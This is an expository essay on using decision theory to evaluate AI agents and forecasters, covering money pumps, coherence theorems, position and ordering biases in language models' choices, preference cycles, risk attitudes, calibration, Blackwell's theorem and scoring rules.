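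Rambachan suggests basing the restriction on earlier research, on law or ethics, or on a comparison of several versions. A legal basis makes a failure easier to interpret. If the law forbids judges to value a defendant's freedom less because of some characteristic, a judge who does so is at fault even if their predictions are perfect. But this approach requires agreement about what the law requires, and a failure still doesn't show whether the judge needs better predictions or better motives.

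Passing proves little. The test accepts any private information that could justify the decisions, including information that the judge never had.

### Running the test on an AI system

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to approve loans. The bank learns whether an applicant repays only if the agent approves the loan, so it faces the same problem as the court. To run Rambachan's test, the bank would need each applicant's details, the agent's decision and the repayment record of everyone approved. It would also have to assign applications at random to agents that differ in leniency, or approve a random sample of the applicants that the agent rejected. Finally, it would have to state which details may affect the value of a loan and which are only evidence about repayment.

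The bank would need thousands of decisions from one unchanged version of the agent. These are easier to collect than judges' decisions, because the bank can submit the same application as often as it likes. Resubmitting an application shows how the agent decides, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The bank also knows everything in the agent's instructions, though not everything the agent learned in training, which could still act as private information. If evaluators can also ask a model for its probabilities, they can check whether its choices shift in the right direction as its stated beliefs change. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses this test.

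### When inconsistency wastes money

The client paid £230 for a fast train on Monday and a slow one on Tuesday. The reverse would have cost £190, so the agent wasted £40 if the client didn't mind which day's journey was faster. Similarly, the office paid £20 over two weeks for six packets of tea and six of coffee, but would have paid £16 if it had bought each week's basket in the other week.

Every violation of GARP wastes money in this way if the goods don't spoil. If the agent had bought each basket in the cycle when it bought the one before it, the office would have had the same goods for less. That requires knowing future prices, but the train agent could have done better without knowing them. It could have tossed a coin on Monday to choose between booking the fast train both days and the slow train both days, which would have cost £210 on average for an average of one fast journey.

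A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that is certain to leave it worse off, like the three paid swaps between X, Y and Z under the three moral theories. Shah criticised the argument that very capable AI will maximise expected utility and pursue goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and others have used money pumps to support that argument. The argument relies on supposed theorems that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.

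Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no such theorems exist. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. It doesn't show that an agent will lose anything by violating an axiom. One of the axioms is *completeness*, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, note that incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life, and argue that decision theory should advise people who have them.

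Thornley points out that an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself from a money pump by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Suppose an agent can't rank mountain weekends against beach weekends, and holds a voucher for a mountain weekend plus £5. Without the rule, it could swap both for a beach weekend, and then swap that for a mountain weekend without the £5. It would then have lost £5 without ever accepting anything it ranked below what it held. With the rule, it would keep the beach weekend, and its preferences could stay incomplete.

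Some critics answer that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better to commit in advance to filling them, and would then act as though its preferences were complete. That may be true of an agent that considers each trade in isolation, but an agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid this loss without filling the gaps. Avoiding it this way can still lead to a bad outcome. In the comments on *Let's look for coherence theorems*, one reader imagines a person who rejects their first suitor, finds all the later ones worse and stays single for life. If the person can't rank being single against being married, their strategy isn't dominated, but few people would call it a success.

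The post contains a counterexample that doesn't depend on gaps. A player may decline to play and get nothing, or name a whole number. They lose if it matches a hidden number and win otherwise. Declining isn't dominated, because any number the player names might be the hidden one. But someone who maximises expected utility will never decline, because whatever probabilities they assign, some number is unlikely enough to be the hidden one that naming it is worth the risk. So an undominated strategy need not maximise any expected utility.

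This is the same failure as in the drug-dose example, and it also relies on infinitely many options. The post notes that the claim holds for games with one decision, by a result called the complete class theorem. This presumably requires finitely many options, since otherwise the player could name the number in a single move. The post leaves open whether the claim holds for longer games with a fixed limit on their length. The broad argument about advanced AI therefore needs more support than its proponents usually give it, but this does not affect the case against paying for a circle of swaps.

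Gaps in a client's preferences also affect what evaluators can conclude from a record. Suppose an agent books a mountain weekend instead of a beach weekend for June, then a beach weekend instead of a mountain weekend plus £5 for July. If the month makes no difference, no utility function that values money fits both bookings. The client gets one weekend of each kind, but could have had the same two weekends and £5 by booking them in the opposite order. If the agent knew about both offers in June, it chose a dominated plan, and the client's inability to rank the weekends doesn't justify that choice. But if the agent didn't know about the July offer in June, it may never have rejected an option that the client would have ranked higher at the time.

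## What consistency tests find in language models

An evaluator can give a language model the same choice many times, changing only the order of the options or a single price, which nobody could do with the New York judges. Economists began running such tests early. Chen and colleagues reported signs of economic rationality in GPT in 2023, and Raman and colleagues published a wider set of tests, STEER, in 2024. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) review this work in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* and note that the apparent rationality was highly sensitive to prompt wording. Several later studies deliberately vary the order or wording, which makes it easier to separate errors from differences in taste.

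### Twelve models choose between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. Each question gave the expected annual return and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of two portfolios, and the model had to answer with a single letter. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and five were commercial, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. All answered without reasoning first.

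A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Buchanan and Foster could read these probabilities directly from the open-weight models, and they mostly estimated them from repeated answers for the commercial ones. They ran six tests, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Test | What a perfect score means | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always answers with one of the letters offered | 1.000 (six models) | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
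| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.000 (Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk gets the higher probability | 1.000 (all) | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | A model that favours A over B and B over C favours A over C | 1.000 (four models) | 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through a point of indifference | 1.000 (all) | 1.000 |
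| Independence | Adding a dominated third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.122 (Gemma 4) |

The perfect monotonicity scores mean that no model favoured a dominated portfolio, provided the client dislikes risk and cares only about the return and the standard deviation. But these were easy questions. The open-weight models typically favoured the better portfolio by odds of more than 400 to 1, so the result doesn't show how they would choose when one portfolio is only slightly better.

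Llama 3.1 8B's independence score corresponds to the odds between two portfolios changing by a factor of about 1.2 after adding a dominated third portfolio. Gemma 4's score corresponds to a factor of about 15.

### Differences in taste

Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's attitude to risk by fitting the utility function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, both in per cent, and a larger β means more aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 for the two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3.

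Suppose a client can have a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%, or a 6% return with a standard deviation of 15%. The riskier portfolio has the higher V when β is below about 0.0054, so GPT-4o (β = 0.007) would favour the safer portfolio and GPT-4o mini (β = 0.004) the riskier one. Neither choice is an error, because some clients are more cautious than others. But a client who delegates the decision without mentioning risk gets a different level of caution from each model.

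A model's choices are harder to defend when its attitude to risk changes with the wording. When Buchanan and Foster put the same information in a compact table, Ministral 3's β fell from 0.011 to 0.004, enough to switch its choice in the example. A client's attitude to risk doesn't depend on the layout of the question, so at least one of the two answers is wrong for the client, unless the client is indifferent between the portfolios.

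### Why small improvements expose errors

Many effects of an option's position also aren't errors, because a model can be indifferent between the options. If two portfolios are identical, either answer is fine, so even a reflexivity score of zero doesn't show an error. Buchanan and Foster go further, writing that this bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are identical.

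The paper's appendix contradicts this. In its test, the open-weight models saw pairs of portfolios in both orders, and the test counted how often a model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different portfolio. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio dominated the other. It happened in 14% of trade-offs, where one portfolio had a higher return and the other a lower risk, and in 42% of comparisons where the fitted utilities were about equal. Reflexivity scores predicted these results poorly. Gemma 4 scored zero on reflexivity, but position decided only 4.4% of its trade-offs, the lowest share of the seven models. Llama 3.1 8B had the best reflexivity score, but position decided 14.4% of its trade-offs.

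An indifferent agent could still have made any one of those choices. To rule out indifference, an evaluator can add a small improvement to whichever option comes second. Let A and B be two hotels, and let A⁺ and B⁺ be the same hotels for £1 less. The evaluator first offers A and B⁺, with A listed first, and then B and A⁺, with B listed first. Suppose the model picks A and then B. If a utility function makes both choices optimal, it must satisfy

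u(A) ≥ u(B⁺) and u(B) ≥ u(A⁺).

If it also gives any value to saving £1, then u(B⁺) > u(B) and u(A⁺) > u(A). Putting these together gives

u(A) ≥ u(B⁺) > u(B) ≥ u(A⁺) > u(A),

which is impossible. So no utility function that values the improvement fits both choices, however the two hotels compare and however small the improvement is. The argument does assume that a hotel's place in the list has no value and says nothing about its quality.

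One improvement would have been enough for a contradiction, since picking A over B⁺ and then B over A is also inconsistent. Using two also shows what the client loses, because the model's choices give them A and B, while the opposite choices would have given them B⁺ and A⁺. The client loses £2 even if they can't rank the hotels, just as the client with the mountain and beach weekends lost £5.

Buchanan and Foster didn't run this test, but we can predict from their estimates how some models would do. Llama 3.1 70B's bias towards the first option was about as strong as the effect of four extra percentage points of expected return, and it hardly varied with the difficulty of the question. If two portfolios had equal fitted utility and returns of about 10%, adding one point to the second portfolio's return would therefore not make it the more likely choice. The model would fail the test in both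 orders, even though a point of return each year is worth much more than £1 to most investors.

### When an added option changes the choice

A poor independence score is weaker evidence of error. If adding a dominated portfolio reduces the odds in favour of A over B from 30:1 to 2:1, a model that always gives its most probable answer will still choose A. A model that samples its answer according to the probabilities will choose B a third of the time instead of about 3%. If B is worse by the model's own ranking, adding the irrelevant option has made mistakes more common.

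*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) measured how often adding an option changes a model's top choice. A commercial model called Jev classified customers' banking queries, first with the original list of categories and then with one more added. Its top choice changed for 15% of queries when the extra category was a clone of an existing one, and for 5% to 6% with other kinds of category. On contested queries, the rates were 31% for clones and 14% to 16% for the others.

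These queries have correct answers, so indifference between the categories can't justify a switch. If the model switches from one existing category to another, at least one of its answers is wrong. But switching to a copy of the right category would be harmless, and some answers may have changed only because the model's probabilities vary from run to run.

### Shopping agents

Allouah and colleagues ran a similar test with ratings on the shopping agents that often missed a 1% discount. They gave one of eight otherwise identical listings a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o chose a lower-rated listing in 71.7% of trials, not far below the 87.5% expected from random choice. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 28.7% of trials, and two Gemini models never did.

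Newer models usually did better. With the 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a high failure rate, while Sonnet 3.7 failed in 21.0% of trials and Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. With the higher rating, however, Sonnet 4 did worse than Sonnet 3.7, which failed in only 6.7% of trials. In some failures, the model's written explanation treated all the listings as identical. In others, it acknowledged that one listing was better but either gave no reason for rejecting it or cited a preference for the "standard" price.

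Sonnet 4 almost always finds the cheapest of eight identical products, but position can still affect its choices. When Allouah and colleagues showed it eight different products, moving one from the bottom row of the page to the top raised its chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price. They estimate that if two products are equally attractive and the one in the bottom row becomes a third cheaper, Sonnet 4 would still favour the one in the top row by about 1.8 to 1. It would therefore often fail the small-improvement test.

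Position still affected the models' choices when Allouah and colleagues told them to ignore it. The effect therefore can't be explained entirely by agents treating a place in the top row as evidence of quality, which might be reasonable because shops often put popular products there.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80,000 trials in which agents based on 17 models chose between two products. In one version, the products had equal ratings but their prices differed by up to 50%. Viewing a product first made GPT-4.1 Nano 92 percentage points more likely to choose it. When the researchers gave the same products equal prices, the effect was 93 points.

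Since the order was random, these figures imply that GPT-4.1 Nano would nearly always have changed its choice if the order had been reversed. If product A cost $25 and product B cost $20, the model would choose A when A came first. If both cost $25, it would choose B when B came first. The model would therefore reject B at $20 but choose it at $25, which is the same contradiction as in the hotel example.

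Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly used position to break ties. When the prices were equal, it favoured the product it viewed second by 47 points, but when they differed, the effect of position fell to 11 points and the cheaper product gained 75 points. GPT-5 and o3 showed no statistically significant effect of position in either case.

The agents also reacted strongly to ratings and promotional messages. A higher rating raised the chance of selection by 81 percentage points for o4-mini, compared with 5 for the human participants, an effect that wasn't statistically significant. Giving ratings more weight doesn't by itself show inconsistency, because someone who always buys the better-rated product is consistent.

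When prices and ratings were equal, promotional messages raised the rate at which GPT-4o chose a product by an average of 62 points. The messages included "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which is a real benefit, and a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter, which is evidence of quality. Calling these reactions errors requires an exclusion restriction, meaning an assumption that the messages should not affect the choice, and that would be a bad assumption for several of them.

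### Preference cycles

If position can decide close choices, it can also create cycles among three or more options. Buchanan and Foster would have missed many of these cycles because they averaged each model's answers over both orders before testing transitivity.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested each order separately. They asked GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama 4 which of two moral violations was worse. Each set of questions compared seven violations, such as causing physical harm or being disloyal, in all 21 possible pairs. In 36 of 60 sets, all of the model's answers fit a single ranking of the violations, whereas random answers would do so only about once in 400 attempts. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking.

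Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. This count exaggerates the problem, because a ranking counts as changed even if the only violations to trade places are two that the model rates about equally bad. But one of Grok's rankings almost completely reversed, with physical harm moving from worst to second-least bad. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over order and severity, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking with physical harm at the top. For three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

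Cycles can also have causes other than order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

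Chawla and colleagues found that no single ranking with random noise explained the models' answers, even when they compared only answers to questions with the same wording and order. Their test is stricter than checking for cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. A model can fail this test and still rank A first, so not every failure is an error. When the questions compare populations or half-lives, however, any cycle must contain at least one false answer.

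Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on a different one each time. Then each answer could be right by some standard, as when the three moral theories together ranked X, Y and Z in a circle, but a client who relied on several answers could still end up paying for a series of swaps that led back to the starting option. Wasson and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Any mixture of noisy rankings of the kind Chawla and colleagues fit would pass another of Wasson and colleagues' tests, but only 13 of the 60 sets passed it, though the two studies used different models and questions.

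Models also produce cycles when they judge other models' writing. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which compares long answers to questions, GPT-4o's judgements formed a cycle in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. Judging at random would produce a cycle in at least a quarter of cases.

### How stable attitudes to risk are

A model's attitude to risk can be consistent across very different tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models and 100 people fly a simulated drone, prioritise patients and invest money. In each task, they rated the danger and then chose how cautiously to act. When its danger ratings were similar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common choice more than 99% of the time, compared with about 80% for Grok 4.

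Five of the six models ranked in the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement after leaving it out. That makes the agreement look stronger than it was, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Three random rankings of five models would all match once in 14,400 attempts, or at most about once in 2,400 if the researchers could choose which of the six to leave out. Grok 4's pattern isn't an error, since someone may sensibly take more risks with a drone than with a patient.

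Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, used a task that separates attitudes to risk from errors. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets on the colour. The more common colour is more likely to win whatever the size of the bet, so backing the other is an error (a stochastically dominated choice) regardless of the player's attitude to risk. All five models almost always backed the more common colour, while people often failed to when the boxes were split six to four. The amount to bet does depend on attitude to risk, and the models' bets differed widely. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points, while Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30%.

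### Reasoning and training

None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and many switched reasoning off. The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Buchanan and Foster let four small open-weight models explain their reasoning before answering, the effect of position grew in all four, even after adjusting for the models' stronger response to differences in value. But GPT-5 and o3, which are trained to reason, had some of the smallest order effects in Cherep and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller reasoning model, favoured the second product by 44 points when prices and ratings were equal.

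Training can reduce position effects more directly. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the utility function V, one with a β of 0.0001, which makes it almost indifferent to risk, and a more cautious one with a β of 0.0045. On new questions, the copies' estimated β values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both scored above 0.98 on reflexivity, up from 0.836 before training, although the more cautious copy still produced cycles in 5 of 120 sets of three portfolios. The two copies would often give a client opposite advice, and the client couldn't use a consistency test to decide which one to use.

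## Forecasting errors that help no decision-maker

People who disagree about how cautious an adviser should be can still agree that a forecast is wrong, because they all want accurate probabilities. Suppose a system gives each of many events an 80% chance, and only half of them happen. Correcting these forecasts to 50% will help some users and harm nobody who takes the forecasts at face value.

### An error for every user

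Suppose each user acts when the forecast is above a threshold t. Acting gains 1 − t if the event happens and loses t if it doesn't, and doing nothing gains 0. If the event happens with probability q, acting gains on average

q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t = q − t.

The threshold depends on the user's values, as it did for the bail judges. A gardener who can cover the plants in a minute may do so at a 10% chance of frost, while a promoter may cancel a concert only if a storm is 90% likely.

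When the system forecasts 80%, a user with t = 0.6 acts and loses 0.1 per case on average. If the system forecasts 50% instead, that user does nothing and avoids that loss. The correction doesn't affect a user with t = 0.4, who acts on either forecast, or a user with t = 0.9, who acts on neither. Users with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8 gain an average of t − 0.5 per case from the correction, and other users gain nothing.

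The argument doesn't depend on thresholds. Take all the cases in which the system gives the same forecast, and let q be the share in which the event happens. A user who takes action a in all of them gets an average utility of

q u(a, 1) + (1 − q) u(a, 0),

where 1 means that the event happens and 0 that it doesn't. A user who is told q chooses the action that makes this average as large as possible, so no other forecast can lead them to a better one.

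A forecaster is *calibrated* if events forecast with probability p happen a share p of the time. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two benefits of calibration for users, "no surprises" and "no regrets". The user with t = 0.6 has both a surprise and a regret, because they expect to gain 0.2 per case but lose 0.1 instead, and would have done better by ignoring the forecast. The user with t = 0.4 has only a surprise, because they expect 0.4 and get 0.1, but acting was still right. According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), if forecasts aren't calibrated, some possible user would do better by responding to them differently.

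The benefit of correcting a forecast depends on decision-makers taking forecasts at face value. Someone who has learned from experience that events this system forecasts at 80% happen only 50% of the time gains nothing when the forecast is corrected to 50%. If nobody tells them about the correction, they may even be worse off, because they might read the new 50% as 30% and fail to act when they should.

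Evaluators also need enough data to know that a forecast is wrong. If a system has given a probability of 80% only ten times and five of the events happened, bad luck could explain it, since a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 3% of the time. A system that never gives the same probability twice is even harder to judge. Gopalan and colleagues study Hu and Wu's *calibration decision loss*, the most that any user with bounded stakes could gain from any correction to the forecasts. They show that no finite number of cases is enough to estimate this loss in general, but that estimation becomes possible if evaluators consider only corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order. They also prove that a standard method, which merges neighbouring forecasts when their observed frequencies are in the wrong order, does nearly as well as the best such correction for every user at once.

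### Calibrated forecasters that nobody can rank

A calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) recounts how Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg made this point with two weather forecasters. The version below has four forecasters, all calibrated, and it rains on half of all days. The last three columns give the average gain per day for users with different thresholds.

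| Forecaster | Forecasts | t = 0.4 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 50% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 80% on half of days, 20% on the rest | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 100% on a quarter of days, 33⅓% on the rest | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| D | 100% when it will rain, 0% when it won't | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Forecaster A always gives the *base rate*, the overall share of days with rain, so users learn nothing about any particular day. Everyone can agree that D is the best of the four and A the worst. But B is better than C for users with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6, and C is better for users with higher thresholds. Choosing between them therefore requires judging whose decisions matter more.

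The statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as useful as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a *garbling* of the first. A garbling is a version of a source with random noise added, where the noise doesn't depend on the truth. For example, someone who hears D's forecast and reverses it with probability 0.2 has the same information as someone who hears B's forecast.

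One direction is easy to prove. Someone with the better source can add the noise themselves and then do whatever the other person would have done, so they can't be worse off. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the other direction with a separating hyperplane, as in the proof that an option that is never best must be dominated. If the second source isn't a garbling of the first, the hyperplane defines a decision problem in which the second source is more useful.

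Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) proved the easy direction, but proved the other only for two possible states, such as rain and no rain. Sherman and Stein extended the result to more states, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof that also covers sources with infinitely many possible signals. With two states, Blackwell's test checks the two sources' forecasts for second-order stochastic dominance, but with the ranking reversed because the more spread-out distribution is better.

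Blackwell's theorem assumes that users know what each signal means. A forecaster who said 0% before every rainy day and 100% before every dry one would be as useful as D to someone who knew to reverse the forecasts, but would always mislead anyone who took them at face value.

### When free information can hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule never expects to lose by looking at free information before choosing. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate this with two urns, one containing ten black marbles and the other ten white. A coin toss selects an urn, and you can take a bet that wins 3 if a marble drawn from it is black and loses 1 if it is white. The bet is worth 1 on average, so you should take it. But if you can first find out which urn was selected, you will bet only when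 it is the black one, which raises your average gain to half of 3, or 1.5.

The reason is that without the information you have to choose the act with the best average, while with it you can choose the best act for each possible message. The average of the maximums is never below the maximum of the averages. Good's theorem is about what you should expect before you look, so you may still be unlucky and learn that the urn is white, in which case your prospects fall from 1 to 0.

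The information must also do the client no harm, as well as being free of charge. A friend who tells you how a novel ends, for example, may spoil the book. So an evaluator can fault an agent for ignoring free information without knowing the client's utility function, provided that the client doesn't mind having the information and nobody else reacts to it.

Other people's reactions create an exception, because better information can leave a decision-maker worse off if others know about it and adjust. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes two firms that make the same product. For example, suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the total number of units. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one firm sees the other's output before choosing. The firm that moves first makes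 6 units, knowing that its rival will see this and make only 3. The price falls to 3, so the better-informed firm earns 9 instead of 16. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) extends Blackwell's comparison to such games.

Good's theorem can also fail for someone with a set of priors. Bradley and Steele change the example so that the urns contain ten black and ten white marbles between them, in unknown proportions. The bet is still worth 1 before you know which urn the coin selected, but once you know, it is worth anything from −1 to 3, through the same dilation as with the organiser's coin at the school fair. A person who follows Γ-maximin would then refuse the bet and get 0, so before the toss they would pay up to 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected.

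Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence. They favour a rule that permits any undominated option, because that rule never requires such a payment, though it sometimes allows one. An evaluator who accepts sets of priors therefore can't treat every refusal of free information as an error.

### Why a single score isn't enough

Researchers usually compare forecasters by a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The most common is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), so lower scores are better. B looks slightly better, with a score of 0.16 to C's 0.167 or so, but only C's forecasts help a user with t = 0.9.

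*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that forecasts can have a better Brier score than the base rate and still leave a user worse off. Suppose half of all events happen, and a forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.2, while always saying 50% scores 0.25. But a user with t = 0.1 gains 0.4 per event by following the base rate and always acting, and only 0.35 by following the forecaster, because they miss a fifth of the events that happen. Correcting the forecasts to 80% and 20% turns this forecaster into B, and the user then always acts and gains 0.4.

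No other single scoring rule would solve this problem. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for every bounded proper scoring rule, some forecasts score as well as the base rate under that rule but substantially worse under another. They also show that each user's losses from following forecasts are a proper scoring rule, so comparing forecasters under every such rule means comparing them for every user.

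Comparing forecasters is manageable for yes-or-no events because every bounded proper scoring rule is essentially a weighted sum of the rules for threshold users. An evaluator can plot each forecaster's score at every threshold, a plot that *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) calls a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never worse than another's, no user who takes the forecasts at face value would be better off with the other forecaster. But it is rare in practice for one curve to be at least as good at every threshold. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) explains that when two forecasters both make ideal use of their information, one with strictly more information wins under every rule. Forecasters who make mistakes generally rank differently under different rules.

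### Guarantees for many users at once

A developer who releases a forecasting system doesn't know who will use it, so several methods aim to protect a whole class of users. These methods differ in which users they cover and what they compare the forecasts with.

*U-calibration* measures how much worse the worst-affected user with bounded utility does by following the forecasts than by following the base rate. Ordinary calibration error is the sum, over all the different forecasts, of the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency times the number of times the forecaster gave that forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if utilities lie between −1 and 1, no user's total shortfall is more than four times this sum.

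Calibration is therefore sufficient to protect users, but not necessary. Suppose a forecaster who always says 50% starts adding a tiny amount before events that will happen and subtracting one before events that won't, using a different amount each time. Every forecast is now unique, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1 and the calibration error is large. Yet every forecast has moved towards the truth and no user does worse, so calibration error doesn't always mean harm to users. U-calibration is only a modest guarantee, though, because a forecaster who always gives the base rate satisfies it perfectly.

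With more than two outcomes, forecasts can be calibrated for each outcome separately and still mislead some users. Full calibration would prevent this, but it requires checking what happens after every possible list of probabilities, and the number of lists can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes *decision calibration*, which avoids checking every list by covering only users who choose among a limited number of actions. For example, a hospital may use a system that distinguishes dozens of skin diseases but have only a few treatments to choose from.

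Each user in the class can calculate in advance how much they will lose on average, and can't do better by using the decision rule of someone else in the class. The amount of data that Zhao and colleagues' method needs to correct forecasts grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes, and the method improved decisions in tests on skin lesions and everyday images. But these guarantees hold on average over all patients, not for any particular patient, and always forecasting the base rate meets them too.

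*Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2025) points out that two decision-calibrated systems can also recommend different treatments for the same patient. Making the systems agree can lead to worse decisions. In an example based on the paper's, half of all patients are certainly healthy and half are certainly ill. One system gives the healthy patients a 40% chance of illness and the ill ones 20%, while the other gives them 60% and 40%. An existing reconciliation procedure changes the first system's forecasts to match the second's, which improves its Brier score from 0.40 to 0.36. But a hospital that uses the first system and treats anyone above 50% now makes the wrong decision for every patient instead of half of them. The procedure raises the average forecast to the true average, but it also moves the healthy patients' forecasts further from the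 truth. Correcting a forecast is sure to be harmless only if the new figure is right for the cases that receive it.

*Omniprediction* is the only standard here that a forecaster who always gives the base rate can fail. *Omnipredictors* (2021) defines it relative to a class of simple prediction rules, such as adding up points for humidity and air pressure. Each user converts the system's probabilities into decisions using a formula based only on their own losses. Every user the guarantee covers must do almost as well as they would with the rule in the class that best suits their purposes. A system that always predicts 50% therefore fails if a humidity rule would help one of those users.

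According to *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024), the original result covers users whose losses are convex and don't change too abruptly. It also requires a class of rules that a computer can learn from data in a certain weak sense. Later work covers other losses. If a rule outside the class is better, users still have no guarantee of matching it.

### Language models as forecasters

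Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the question and couldn't look anything up. These are the Brier scores for questions resolved from June 30, 2025 onwards:

| Model | Brier score | Score of the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 |
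| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 |

The Brier score is the sum of two parts minus a third:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution.

Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Resolution can't be negative, so Qwen2.5 7B had a calibration error of at least 0.018. Correcting it would help some people who trust the model and harm none of them, so it is an error for every user, as in the 80% example. The Claude models' scores are harder to interpret. Their resolution exceeded their calibration error by 0.024 to 0.033, but a model could get such a score by being well calibrated and slightly informative or by being informative and overconfident.

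Opus 4.6 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.1, and the two Sonnets' scores didn't differ significantly. Li and colleagues chose the June date so that the models couldn't have seen the answers in training, but Sonnet 4.6's training data run to January 2026. This probably didn't help it much, because none of the Claude models scored better on questions resolved before 2025, whose answers they were more likely to have seen.

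These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones with access to news may do much better. Extra information seems to help. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tested predictions about which words companies would mention in calls with investors, and found that models were better calibrated when they were given the market's probability and asked to evaluate it.

Li and colleagues scored each question separately, so their results don't show whether a model's forecasts contradict each other. An evaluator can test for that without waiting for outcomes. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and, asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't. A user with t = 0.55 who acts on both forecasts gains 0.45 on one and loses 0.55 on the other, for a net loss of 0.1 whether or not the bill passes. The two forecasts' squared errors add up to 0.52 either way, whereas answering 50%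 to both questions would give 0.5.

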